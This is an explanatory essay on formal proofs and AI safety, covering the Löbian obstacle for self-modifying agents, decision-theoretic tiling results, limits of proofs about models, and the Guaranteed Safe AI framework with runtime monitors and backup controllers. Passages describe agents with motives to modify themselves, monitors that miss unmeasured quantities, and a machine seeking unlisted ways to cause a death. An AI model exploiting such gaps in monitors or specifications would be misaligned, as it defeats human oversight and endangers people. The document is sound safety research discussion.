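But success in mathematics may not carry over fully to agents. A conjecture stays the same while an AI system searches for a proof, but designers still working out what they want will keep changing the specification. A learned component may also be harder to verify than ordinary code. If the warehouse machine forecasts demand with a network of millions of learned numbers, there may be no short explanation of why its forecasts never lead it to overfill the warehouse, and so no short proof for an AI system to find. It would be easier to prove that a governor blocks any order that exceeds the free space, but this would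 not show that the machine orders the right goods. Jilk separately doubts that proofs about an agent's intentions or actions would guarantee good consequences.

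## What an agent can prove about its successors

If designers allow only successors that come with a checkable proof, an agent that builds a successor has to find its proof. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that their proof-based agent has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. They were looking for a way of making decisions that tiles. A feature of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to change it in later versions, so it repeats from one version to the next like a tile across a floor.

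### A machine that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal and a theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. An action is called safe if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.

Suppose the warehouse machine works this way, and its goal is to avoid overfilling the building this year. If it has room for 60 pallets and can prove that an order of 40 will fit, it may place the order. It may also build a successor and hand control to it, if it can prove that doing so is safe too.

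An agent cannot check in advance everything its successor will do, because the successor is meant to find plans the agent would never find itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions, a requirement they call the Vingean principle. The agent has to rely on general facts about the successor's design. For example, it can check that the successor's robots move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof that the movement is safe.

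### Why the parent cannot approve its equal

Let the successor use the same theory T and the same rule for acting. Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's program shows that if it takes an action c, then □(c is safe).
2. If □(c is safe), then c is safe.
3. So if the successor takes c, then c is safe.

The parent can prove the first line by reading the program. It also has to prove the second line in T, for every action c. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T also proves φ. The parent can therefore prove the second line only for actions that it can already prove safe, even though nobody would adopt T without believing its theorems. To prove the line for every action, it would need a proof that every action is safe, including an order for a million pallets. More generally, a theory that proved □φ →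 φ for every φ would prove it for "0 = 1", and so would prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

- (a) If T proves X, then T proves □X.
- (b) T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
- (c) T proves □X → □□X.

It also uses a technique of Gödel's for constructing a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ", so that T proves L to be equivalent to □L → φ. Then:

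1. T proves L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By (a) and (b), T proves □L → □(□L → φ). By (b) again, it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Together with the previous step, this gives □L → □φ.
4. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By (a), T proves □L. From this and step 4, T proves φ.

The difficulty remains even when the parent has unlimited computing power to search for proofs. A Gödel machine would face the same difficulty in judging a rewrite that replaced its proof searcher.

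### Three generations

An agent can, however, approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁. Suppose the first warehouse machine reasons in T₂. It can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, because the second line of the argument is now an axiom. That successor can approve a third machine that reasons in T₀. The third machine has no axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, so it can approve a fourth only if the fourth reasons in a still weaker theory.

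Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred successors before the extra axioms run out. Starting with a theory in which all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can be proved trustworthy doesn't remove the limit, because the first machine must choose a particular one of them for its successor. If it chooses T₅₀₀₀, only 5,000 more successors can follow. Logicians can define longer infinite sequences of theories, but every descending path through them ends after finitely many steps.

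Each generation can also prove fewer mathematical theorems than its parent. A standard example is a game in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster, the hydra, which may grow many new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually. T₀ can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights, because T₁ can show that T₀ has a proof for each height, and T₁ has an axiom that T₀'s proofs are right. If a scheduling routine stopped for the same reason that the hydra dies, the second warehouse machine could certify that it stops on every input, but the third could not.

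### Ways round the obstacle

Loosening the rule for acting does not solve the problem. Suppose the machine counts an action as acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. A chain of such proofs need not end in a proof of safety. Under this definition T proves "if □(c is acceptable), then c is acceptable" for every c, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, and the machine would order the million pallets.

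Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two repairs that work in a limited sense. The first reverses the sequence of theories, so that each theory has axioms stating that the next one is sound, and the sequence never ends. In its plain form this is inconsistent. T₀ could turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one. Since its axioms state that T₁ is sound, T₀ could then prove its own soundness. To prevent this, they changed the axioms so that the nth theory states that the next one is sound only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can check this condition for any given n, so it never prevents a parent from approving a particular successor. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, so it cannot raise all the indices at once.

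The drawback is that an agent reasoning in T₀ falsely believes that standard set theory is contradictory. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent. The agent therefore concludes that some n violates the condition, which would make set theory contradictory. Such an agent can have successors indefinitely without their reasoning falling below a fixed standard, but few designers would want to put a machine with that belief in charge of a warehouse or anything else.

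Their other repair adds an unknown number κ to the theory, with an axiom that if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true once κ − 1 replaces κ. If a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent concludes that the action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent because κ could be 0, which would give the axiom no effect. Whenever κ could be n, it could also be n + 1, so people looking at the system from outside can see that κ may be as large as they like and that the successors are safe for any number of steps. The agent cannot see this, and its proofs all carry the condition that κ has not reached 0. It is also unclear what κ would stand for in a machine's beliefs about a warehouse.

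Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, described these as partial technical solutions and said that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended it by analogy with chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is far from enough to build a good program, but someone who did not know even that would have no hope of building one. He admitted that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying AI.

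### Hibbard's two replies

Hibbard answers that the obstacle doesn't arise for an agent that reasons only about finite sets, and that an agent in a finite universe needs nothing more. This is correct in principle, because a successor with limited memory can hold only finitely many proofs, and its parent could check each one to confirm that none has a false conclusion. But checking them one at a time takes at least as much work as simulating the successor, which the parent was trying to avoid. A single argument covering every limit on proof length wouldn't work either, because a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed blocks it in much the same way.

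Hibbard's reply works better if the successor doesn't act on proofs. Suppose it orders pallets only when the number ordered is no greater than the number of free spaces. The parent can prove once, in T, that this rule prevents overfilling. It never needs to assume that T's theorems are true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But the successor can then act only for reasons its parent foresaw. With 60 spaces free, it won't order 70 pallets, even if it could have proved that 20 stored pallets will leave before the lorry arrives.

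Hibbard's other reply is that agents which rely on proof are too inefficient to act intelligently. This is hard to dispute for an agent that must prove every action safe. The warehouse machine cannot prove that a supplier will deliver on Tuesday, and Yudkowsky himself calls first-order logic, the logic the paper uses, a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. But he proposes proof only for certain changes an agent makes to its own code, which take place inside a chip that behaves very predictably. His main reason is that risk builds up over many changes. Hibbard's objection is weaker there, and it has weakened further now that AI systems can write large formal proofs. Efficiency is also not the only problem, since even a machine with a perfect and instantaneous theorem prover would be unable to approve its equal.

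### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that weighs probabilities does not need to be certain that its successor is right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of reasoning.

To see why, replace "T proves φ" with "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.9". Löb's theorem would then become the claim that if the agent can prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ", it can prove φ. Let φ be "0 = 1". A sensible agent can prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.01, so it can prove that the assumption "I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least 0.9" is false. Since anything follows from a false assumption, it can prove "if I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". But it cannot prove that 0 = 1, so the claim fails. This argument does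 not work for T, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that it has no proof of "0 = 1".

The original argument fails at fact (c) because an agent cannot know its own probabilities exactly. An agent that gives φ a probability of at least 0.9 may be almost certain that this probability is above 0.899, 0.8999, or any other number below 0.9, but the argument works only if there is no gap.

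This removes an objection but doesn't show how to build an agent. A theory of probability that describes its own probabilities in this approximate way exists mathematically, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) states that the theory does not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Researchers still had to find a version that a computer could run, and then show a self-modifying agent using it.

An agent that reasons with probabilities can also be misled by true but selective evidence. A valid proof stays valid however many facts are added to its premises, so a machine can check proofs from an untrusted source. But if an untrusted planning program reports 30 occasions on which a proposed upgrade worked and leaves out 40 on which it failed, the report will mislead the machine even if every item is true. For this reason, Yudkowsky did not expect the separation between a part that suggests and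 a part that verifies to carry over to agents that maximise expected utility.

### Trusting one's own later decisions

Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other, given a particular range of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones. They apply the same definition of trust to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to an AI system deciding whether to leave people alone.

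An ordinary maximiser of expected utility can fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays after heads has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore modify itself, if it could, so that it would pay after heads.

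Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The agent evaluates actions with its prior, even after it has seen the coin. UDT has two main versions. In UDT 1.0 the agent chooses one action at a time, each as a response to one observation, while in UDT 1.1 it chooses its whole policy in a single calculation.

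For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need to assume only "policy fairness", meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another behaves identically without it. If one robot would rewire itself with a soldering iron, another could pretend to and then do whatever the rewired robot would have done. Under policy fairness, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could punish agents that leave themselves unchanged. Policy fairness fails, for example, when the customer reads the paperclip machine's code and pays only if it is a certain program.

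Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because it leaves nothing for the agent to trust. The first calculation settles every later decision, which no powerful agent could do in practice, and the Vingean principle no longer applies.

### When separate decisions go wrong

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability 0.8, green has an expected payoff of 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. It would get $10 if it could press green and also rewire itself to press green in the other round, so it has a strong motive to modify itself.

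The first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming "policy coordination". This means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions, taken singly, must look at least as good as the agent's own action at that point. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but a single green press looks worse than red. The theorem follows from policy coordination and policy fairness. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to modify itself at some point. By fairness, the policy that behaves identically without self-modification is equally good overall. By coordination, that policy's action at that point must look at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

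The authors think the theorem relies too heavily on the coordination assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". The assumption is that the agent already thinks well of its own choices, which is close to assuming the theorem's conclusion that the agent trusts itself.

### A proof in full

Their next theorem tries to derive the trust from what the agent knows about its own way of deciding. Take two decisions, one now and one later. Write E(a) for the utility the agent expects, by its prior, if it does a now. Write E(a, a′) for what it expects if it does a now and a′ later. Let m be a self-modifying action that looks from outside like the ordinary action b and forces the agent to do c later. The theorem has five assumptions:

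- **Limited self-modification.** m changes only one other decision, and c is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing c is worth exactly as much as doing c anyway, so E(m) = E(b, c).
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Let J stand for "later I do whatever belongs to the best pair of actions". ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.) The agent expects at least as much from its best action now combined with J as the best pair is actually worth by its own reckoning.
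- **Action coordination.** Let S stand for "later I do whatever is best when I consider that decision on its own". The agent is certain that J and S pick the same action.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow S, though it need not know which action that will be.

In the table, each maximum runs over the ordinary actions available now, and in the third line also over all the actions available later.

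| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| E(m) = E(b, c) | fine-grained fairness |
| ≤ max E(a, c) | b is one of the actions a |
| ≤ max E(a, a′) | c is one of the actions a′ |
| ≤ max E(a, J) | faith in joint argmax |
| = max E(a, S) | action coordination |
| = max E(a) | the agent is already certain of S, so assuming it changes nothing |

The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent never has to know what it will do later.

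For example, suppose the warehouse machine chooses a supplier in the morning and a delivery route in the afternoon. Supplier A with the coast road is the best pair, worth 8, and supplier A with the motorway is worth 6. The machine can get 8 by ordering from A and hard-wiring the coast road. If it trusts its afternoon calculation, ordering from A and leaving the route open is also worth at least 8, so it has no reason to hard-wire the route.

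But suppose the machine hasn't yet done the afternoon's calculation and assigns a 25 per cent chance to the result favouring the motorway. Leaving the route open is then worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5, so the machine prefers to modify itself. It still knows how it will decide, but not how good the decision will be.

Demski and colleagues see this as a serious weakness. The agent has to know the value of its future action, or overestimate it, even though it need not know the action itself. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Their criticism seems right. An agent with limited computing power wants a more capable successor because it cannot work out the best action now, and it usually cannot work out that action's value then either.

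They are also dissatisfied with the narrow range of modifications, but expect any realistic theorem to retain some limit. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it has seen only part of the consequences. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

### Letting the faith be slightly wrong

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) replaces the exact assumption with an approximate one, under which the agent may underestimate the value of its own later choice by up to ε. The fourth step of the proof becomes max E(a, a′) ≤ max E(a, J) + ε. The proof uses this step only once, and the later steps are equalities, so the final bound has the same ε. The agent may still prefer a self-modification, but by at most ε. For the warehouse machine, ε is 0.5, which is exactly what it gains by hard-wiring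 the coast road. The paper also allows for errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its decision procedure, and adds them to the bound.

This is an improvement, because an agent that is nearly right about itself has only a weak motive to interfere with itself. But the machine will still hard-wire the road for a gain of 0.5, or even 0.005, unless changing itself also causes a larger loss.

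The paper then gives conditions under which the error, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero as the agent learns. One set of conditions requires, among other things, that the agent's choices at the two decisions be independent. Another drops this requirement but requires the agent to try every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The agent can do this without performing any irreversible modification, because fine-grained fairness implies that the modification m is worth the same as doing b and then c, which the agent can try directly.

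An average error that tends to zero is a weak guarantee. Suppose the error is 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on every other day. After 1,024 days, 11 have been bad and the average error is about 0.01. The average keeps falling, but the bad days never stop, and on any one of them the agent may make a change it cannot undo. Exploration has a similar problem, since some ordinary combinations of actions are disastrous even without any modification.

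The results also assume that a modification fixes one decision and leaves the agent's system of beliefs unchanged. The paper does not resolve the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with, in which a successor learns with its own system and its probabilities have to be compared with the agent's.

### An agent that has not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues trace the remaining difficulties to what they call computational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the results of calculations the agent has not yet done. They hope to build on logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computing time. It is promising because it copes with some kinds of reasoning about oneself. But an updateless agent judges everything by its earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor can be almost anything.

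Suppose the coin in the example may be biased, and the agent first sees several trial tosses. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay the $10 if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and act as though the coin were fair. An updateless agent uses new information except where it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, which would make a bad starting point less harmful. They conjecture that some extra conditions on logical induction would make this possible, and expect the resulting theorem to be more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

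### Motive and hardware

Every theorem here concerns the changes an agent would prefer to make to itself. None of them rules out a change that leaves the agent equally well off, so the agent might still make one. Hibbard's proof would allow such changes without his rule about ties.

The theorems also assume that whatever the agent decides happens. In Demski and colleagues' formalism, a self-modification always works as intended, and the details of the hardware don't matter as long as it runs the software faithfully. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent likewise approves a successor based on its program. If water from the leaking roof reaches the server room and flips a bit in the proof checker, the successor may accept an invalid proof, even though neither agent had an incentive to change anything.

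## From a proof about a model to a claim about the world

Water in a server room cannot make a theorem false, but it can stop the theorem from applying to the machine in that room. Every proof is about a model, in which, for instance, memory keeps whatever the program writes to it. The argument that nobody can get from such a proof to certainty about a real agent runs as follows:

1. A proof establishes that a statement holds in a formal model.
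2. The statement follows for a real agent only if the model is right about the machine that runs the agent, about the agent's surroundings and about its goal, in every respect that the proof depends on.
3. The model may be wrong about any of them.
4. No proof inside the model can exclude this. If one of the axioms is that memory never changes by itself, the same theorems follow whichever chip is in the machine. Designers could derive the axiom from a more detailed model of the chip, but they would then have to assume that this second model is right.
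5. So even a flawless proof does not prove that a real agent keeps its design intention.

The argument is sound, but it applies equally to bridges, which people cross every day without a proof that the steel matches the engineers' equations. By itself, it gives no reason to expect an agent to fail. The likelihood of failure depends on how often such models are wrong and what happens when they are. Model errors are a greater problem for agents than for bridges, because an agent that searches widely for ways to raise its utility may find one that exists only because the model is wrong.

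Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the conclusion in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a proof that a superintelligent AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that they are not asking for one. They don't consider the lack of a proof the main problem, because they think the danger is large by default.

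### The machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof about an algorithm does not guarantee how a physical machine will behave. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, from a program that makes a physical computer behave in a certain way. An algorithm's properties follow from definitions, so people can prove things about it. What a running program does also depends on physical causes, such as the voltage in a circuit, which people can learn about only from experience. A proof that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list therefore cannot guarantee that a sorted list will appear on the screen.

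Computer scientists replied, some of them angrily, that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, since people who verified programs did not claim to prove anything about circuits. They were in effect accepting his logic but disputing its importance. A programmer's mistake is present in every copy of a program, while a faulty transistor affects one computer, so a proof that rules out the mistake is worth having even if it doesn't rule out the faulty transistor. But a designer who wants to know whether a particular agent will keep its design intention needs to know about both the program and the hardware it runs on.

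Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors that proofs had missed. A distributed system consists of several computers that cooperate over a network, such as servers that all keep copies of the warehouse's orders. The study examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose builders had verified them with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Many were serious, crashing servers, returning wrong results to clients, or invalidating the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to give.

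The cause in each case was a false assumption that the verified parts relied on. According to MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, these systems depend on an unverified operating system to send their messages, on unverified tools (including the verifier itself), and on unverified specifications. A specification may require too little. Suppose the warehouse machine sends the instruction "ship 40 pallets", gets no confirmation and sends it again. If the specification requires only that the robots carry out every instruction they receive, a system that ships 80 pallets satisfies it.

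The 16 bugs are good evidence that models of verified software go wrong in practice. They are weaker evidence against proof, because the study could not count the bugs that the proofs had already removed. They also suggest that testers should look where verified code meets everything else, which includes the hardware below the operating system. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in some real memory chips, activity in one part can change data in another, although the circuit diagram rules this out.

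An agent that modifies itself keeps creating new places where the proof's assumptions could fail. When the warehouse machine moves part of its planning to rented computers, a proof about the planner remains valid, but the planner now relies on another company's operating system, chips and network. Somebody has to recheck the old assumptions after each such change, and the agent may make changes faster than people can check them.

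### The surroundings

Hibbard gives three reasons why any agent's model of its environment is an approximation. The agent has observed only part of the environment, it has limited computing power for inferring a model from its observations, and it cannot infer anything without a prior, which the observations do not supply.

The prior can have a large effect even when the data look clear. Suppose a supplier has made 40 deliveries, all on time. One warehouse machine started by treating every rate of lateness from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and it now gives the next delivery a 1 in 42 chance (2.4 per cent) of being late. A second machine started with a probability of one half that this supplier is never late, and spread the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 per cent. It now gives a chance of 1 in 1,764 (about 0.06 per cent). Given their priors, the second machine can validly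 prove that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, and the first can validly prove that it is not.

More data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. After 400 punctual deliveries, the two figures are 1 in 402 and about 1 in 160,000. Both have fallen, but the ratio between them has grown from 42 to 402. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary delay, since both risks are small, but it could determine whether the machine risks an event that would destroy the warehouse.

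Hibbard concludes that an agent can at best achieve some probability that its statements about the world are true. If the environment can edit the agent's memory, even that probability is less reliable, because the record of 40 deliveries may be false.

He adds that the laws of physics are not settled. People do not know the exact state of the environment, or even the right mathematical form for expressing it, and he thinks advanced AI may never finish the search. Since an agent's internal states are also physical, he says no one can strictly prove statements about them either.

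For a warehouse, unsettled physics is a minor worry. Physicists have tested their theories of ordinary matter very precisely, and the known gaps concern conditions such as those inside black holes. In practice, though, nobody can calculate from these theories how a cardboard box will crumple, let alone when a customer will cancel an order. Engineers instead use simpler models fitted to measurements, and these models may fail outside the measured range. Unsettled physics would matter more if an agent could discover effects unknown to its designers, because their model would then leave out some of the agent's options.

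### The goal

A proof can also fall short of what people want because they specified the wrong thing. Cryptographers have long dealt with this problem, as Luke Muehlhauser described for MIRI in 2013. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by factoring a certain large number. Cryptographers came to call systems with such proofs "provably secure".

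The phrase overstated what had been proved. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, so the proof showed only that breaking the system was at least as hard as a problem people believed to be hard. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice could break the system much more easily. Rabin's theorem was still true, but its formal requirements did not cover that trick. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually leave out.

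Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a new type of digital signature with a proof of its security, and two years later another group showed an easy way to break it. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed. Proof-checking software now makes such errors much rarer, but it doesn't help when the requirements omit an attack.

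Muehlhauser expected the specification to be harder to get right for AI than for encryption, because defining good behaviour involves philosophy, which he thinks people do badly. He still wanted proofs, and held that a system with a proof of correctness might work, while one without a proof definitely would not. His examples are all systems that failed despite a proof. They support his view that a proof is not enough, but they do not show that a system without one is certain to fail.

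Rules that look precise can be impossible to follow. Hibbard considers "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed". If an agent can stop a hitman only by killing him, it breaks the rule whatever it does. Telling the agent to minimise deaths removes the contradiction, but an agent with limited resources can solve the resulting optimisation problem only approximately.

Jilk separates three things that a proof about an agent's conduct might concern: the agent's intentions, its actions, and their consequences. People care mainly about the consequences, but proofs are easiest to find for intentions. He imagines an agent with a smaller agent inside it. The inner agent receives the same inputs and has only two possible outputs, which mean "I will choose a good action" and "I will choose a bad action". Its designers program it always to give the first. They can easily prove that it never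 gives the second, so the agent has provably good intentions. But the proof does not cover the rest of the program, which determines what happens.

No engineer would be satisfied with that proof, but Jilk thinks a serious 2013 proposal by Michael Fisher and colleagues has a milder form of the same defect. They verify the part of an autonomous system that makes high-level decisions, using abstract beliefs and goals, and leave perception and movement to other components. (Muehlhauser mentions the same design as one possible way to build an advanced AI whose top layer can be formally verified.) In the warehouse, such a proof might establish that the planner never decides to store more pallets than it believes there is room for. If a camera mistakes a stack of pallets for empty floor, the planner will overfill the building even though the proof still holds.

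Jilk calls this leaving out the hard part. That criticism is fair if someone presents the proof as a guarantee about the building, but the proof is still useful. It shows that the planner will overfill the building only if it has a false belief or if something other than the planner moves the pallets, so the designers know to focus on the cameras.

Proofs about a machine's actions also fall short of guaranteeing good consequences. Suppose designers forbid a machine to kill and define killing by a list of methods and weapons. Jilk is confident that no such list will ever be complete, and a machine that gains from a death will find a method not on it. If they instead forbid it to cause a death, they have to specify what counts as causing one, which is also difficult. To choose rules for actions that guarantee good consequences, designers would have to work backwards from the consequences through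 a model of the world. People can predict many physical systems, such as three bodies that attract one another, only so far ahead, and their models of psychology and society are far worse. Jilk therefore wants researchers to stop using the language of certainty about general AI altogether, though he allows that proofs may give some confidence that one design is safer than another.

### Guaranteed safe AI

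Other researchers think proofs about models can provide most of the safety people need. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* that AI will soon make these proofs feasible, partly by helping people understand the inner workings of trained networks. They consider such proofs the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

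*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a general framework. Nora Ammann, another co-author, summarised and defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In this framework, a powerful AI system can only propose actions, and a proposal takes effect only if it passes a check with three parts. A world model describes what would happen if the proposal took effect. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the proposal meets the specification according to the world model.

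This resembles Jilk's governor, with a world model added so that the rules can refer to consequences. The separation puts the assumptions in two places, the world model and the specification, where people other than the designers can read them and object, but it does not refute the argument that a proof is only about a model.

The guarantees need not be absolute. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of proof, which might look like this in the warehouse:

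| What the proof establishes | Example |
|---|---|
| A statement is true | Two cranes never work in the same aisle at the same time |
| A probability has a definite upper limit | The chance that the cold store gets warmer than 5 °C this week is at most 1 per cent |
| A calculation would arrive at a correct limit if it ran for long enough | The limit on that chance currently looks like 1 per cent, and the figure becomes more trustworthy as the calculation continues |

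All three hold relative to the world model, which may itself include uncertainty. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, likewise says that the approach does not rely on a failure rate of zero.

### Models that claim less

Ammann's main reply to the argument from false models is that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that the cold store will stay below 5 °C can be right without predicting the temperature at any moment. In formal methods, such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that will happen and some things that will not.

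The warehouse robot's guarantee fails when oil on the floor lengthens its braking distance. To prevent this, the designers can assume from the start that the robot needs up to 4 metres to brake from 2 metres per second. It also travels 1 metre in the half-second before it brakes, so it may need 5 metres to stop. It detects obstacles at only 3 metres, so the designers have to lower the speed limit. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 1.5 metres per second the robot travels at most 0.75 metres before it brakes and 2.25 metres while it brakes, for a total of 3 metres. The guarantee then holds on the oily floor, with a speed limit that is a quarter lower.

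The new premise is still a claim about the world, and it is false if the robot's brakes fail completely. But it is weaker than the old one, so it is more likely to be true. The designers could assume still less and slow the robot further. If they assume nothing about the brakes, they can prove only that a robot that never moves will never hit anything. Ammann and her critics disagree largely about whether, for the problems that matter, any model is both true and useful.

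Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that there is a way to get from a proof about a model to a claim about the world. He points out that no engineered system comes with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world, although such proofs would be worth a great deal of money. His best example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs would not cause its software to fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about whether a short circuit might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

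Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a machine that makes DNA and provably cannot make certain dangerous pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than that one. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, which are scarce. A team at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain.

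Ammann answers that safety does not require a precise prediction. It would be enough to prove that a virus cannot enter human cells, even if the test also rejected some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her post, Omohundro describes a simpler arrangement, in which a board of experts approves a list of safe sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. This can work, but the proof no longer covers the biology, so it would still hold if the board approved a harmful sequence and the machine made it.

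Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Its wiring may differ from the design, or somebody may have built in a secret way to control it. Inspectors might have to take it apart and then keep checking it. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but she grants that people must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

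His remaining objection is that AI will not help enough until it is too late. He accepted that AI would be good at finding proofs, and it has since become so. But he said the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where millions of hours of expert work have left people far from what they need. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find surprising cases that reveal mistakes in it, with people still able to read and correct the model. This seems plausible for well-understood systems, although no program can check a model of the warehouse against the real warehouse the way a proof checker checks a proof.

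### Monitors, backups and single bits

Because the model may still be wrong, Ammann adds defences that work while the system is running. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two diverge, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. In one version, the advanced controller only has to stay in situations from which this backup can recover, so it would be enough to prove safety over very short periods rather than indefinitely. The warehouse robot's planner could choose any route, as long as the verifier confirmed every few moments that the backup still had room to stop.

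Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* Ammann was also answering, replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is not quite right, because the guarantee holds only if the model is true, and the monitor tests whether it is. But he has a point, since the word "guaranteed" obscures the fact that safety comes from the monitor and the backup where the model fails. The monitor can miss a quantity that it does not measure, and it detects the oil only after the robot has begun to slide. The proof that the backup can recover also depends on a model being true.

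Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and described the whole approach as vaporware, a product its makers have announced but not built. Another commenter thought that unfair because the framework was less than a year old and projects were already under way. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration. That is a reasonable way to settle the matter, because neither he nor Ammann can show in general how many systems have a model that is both true and useful.

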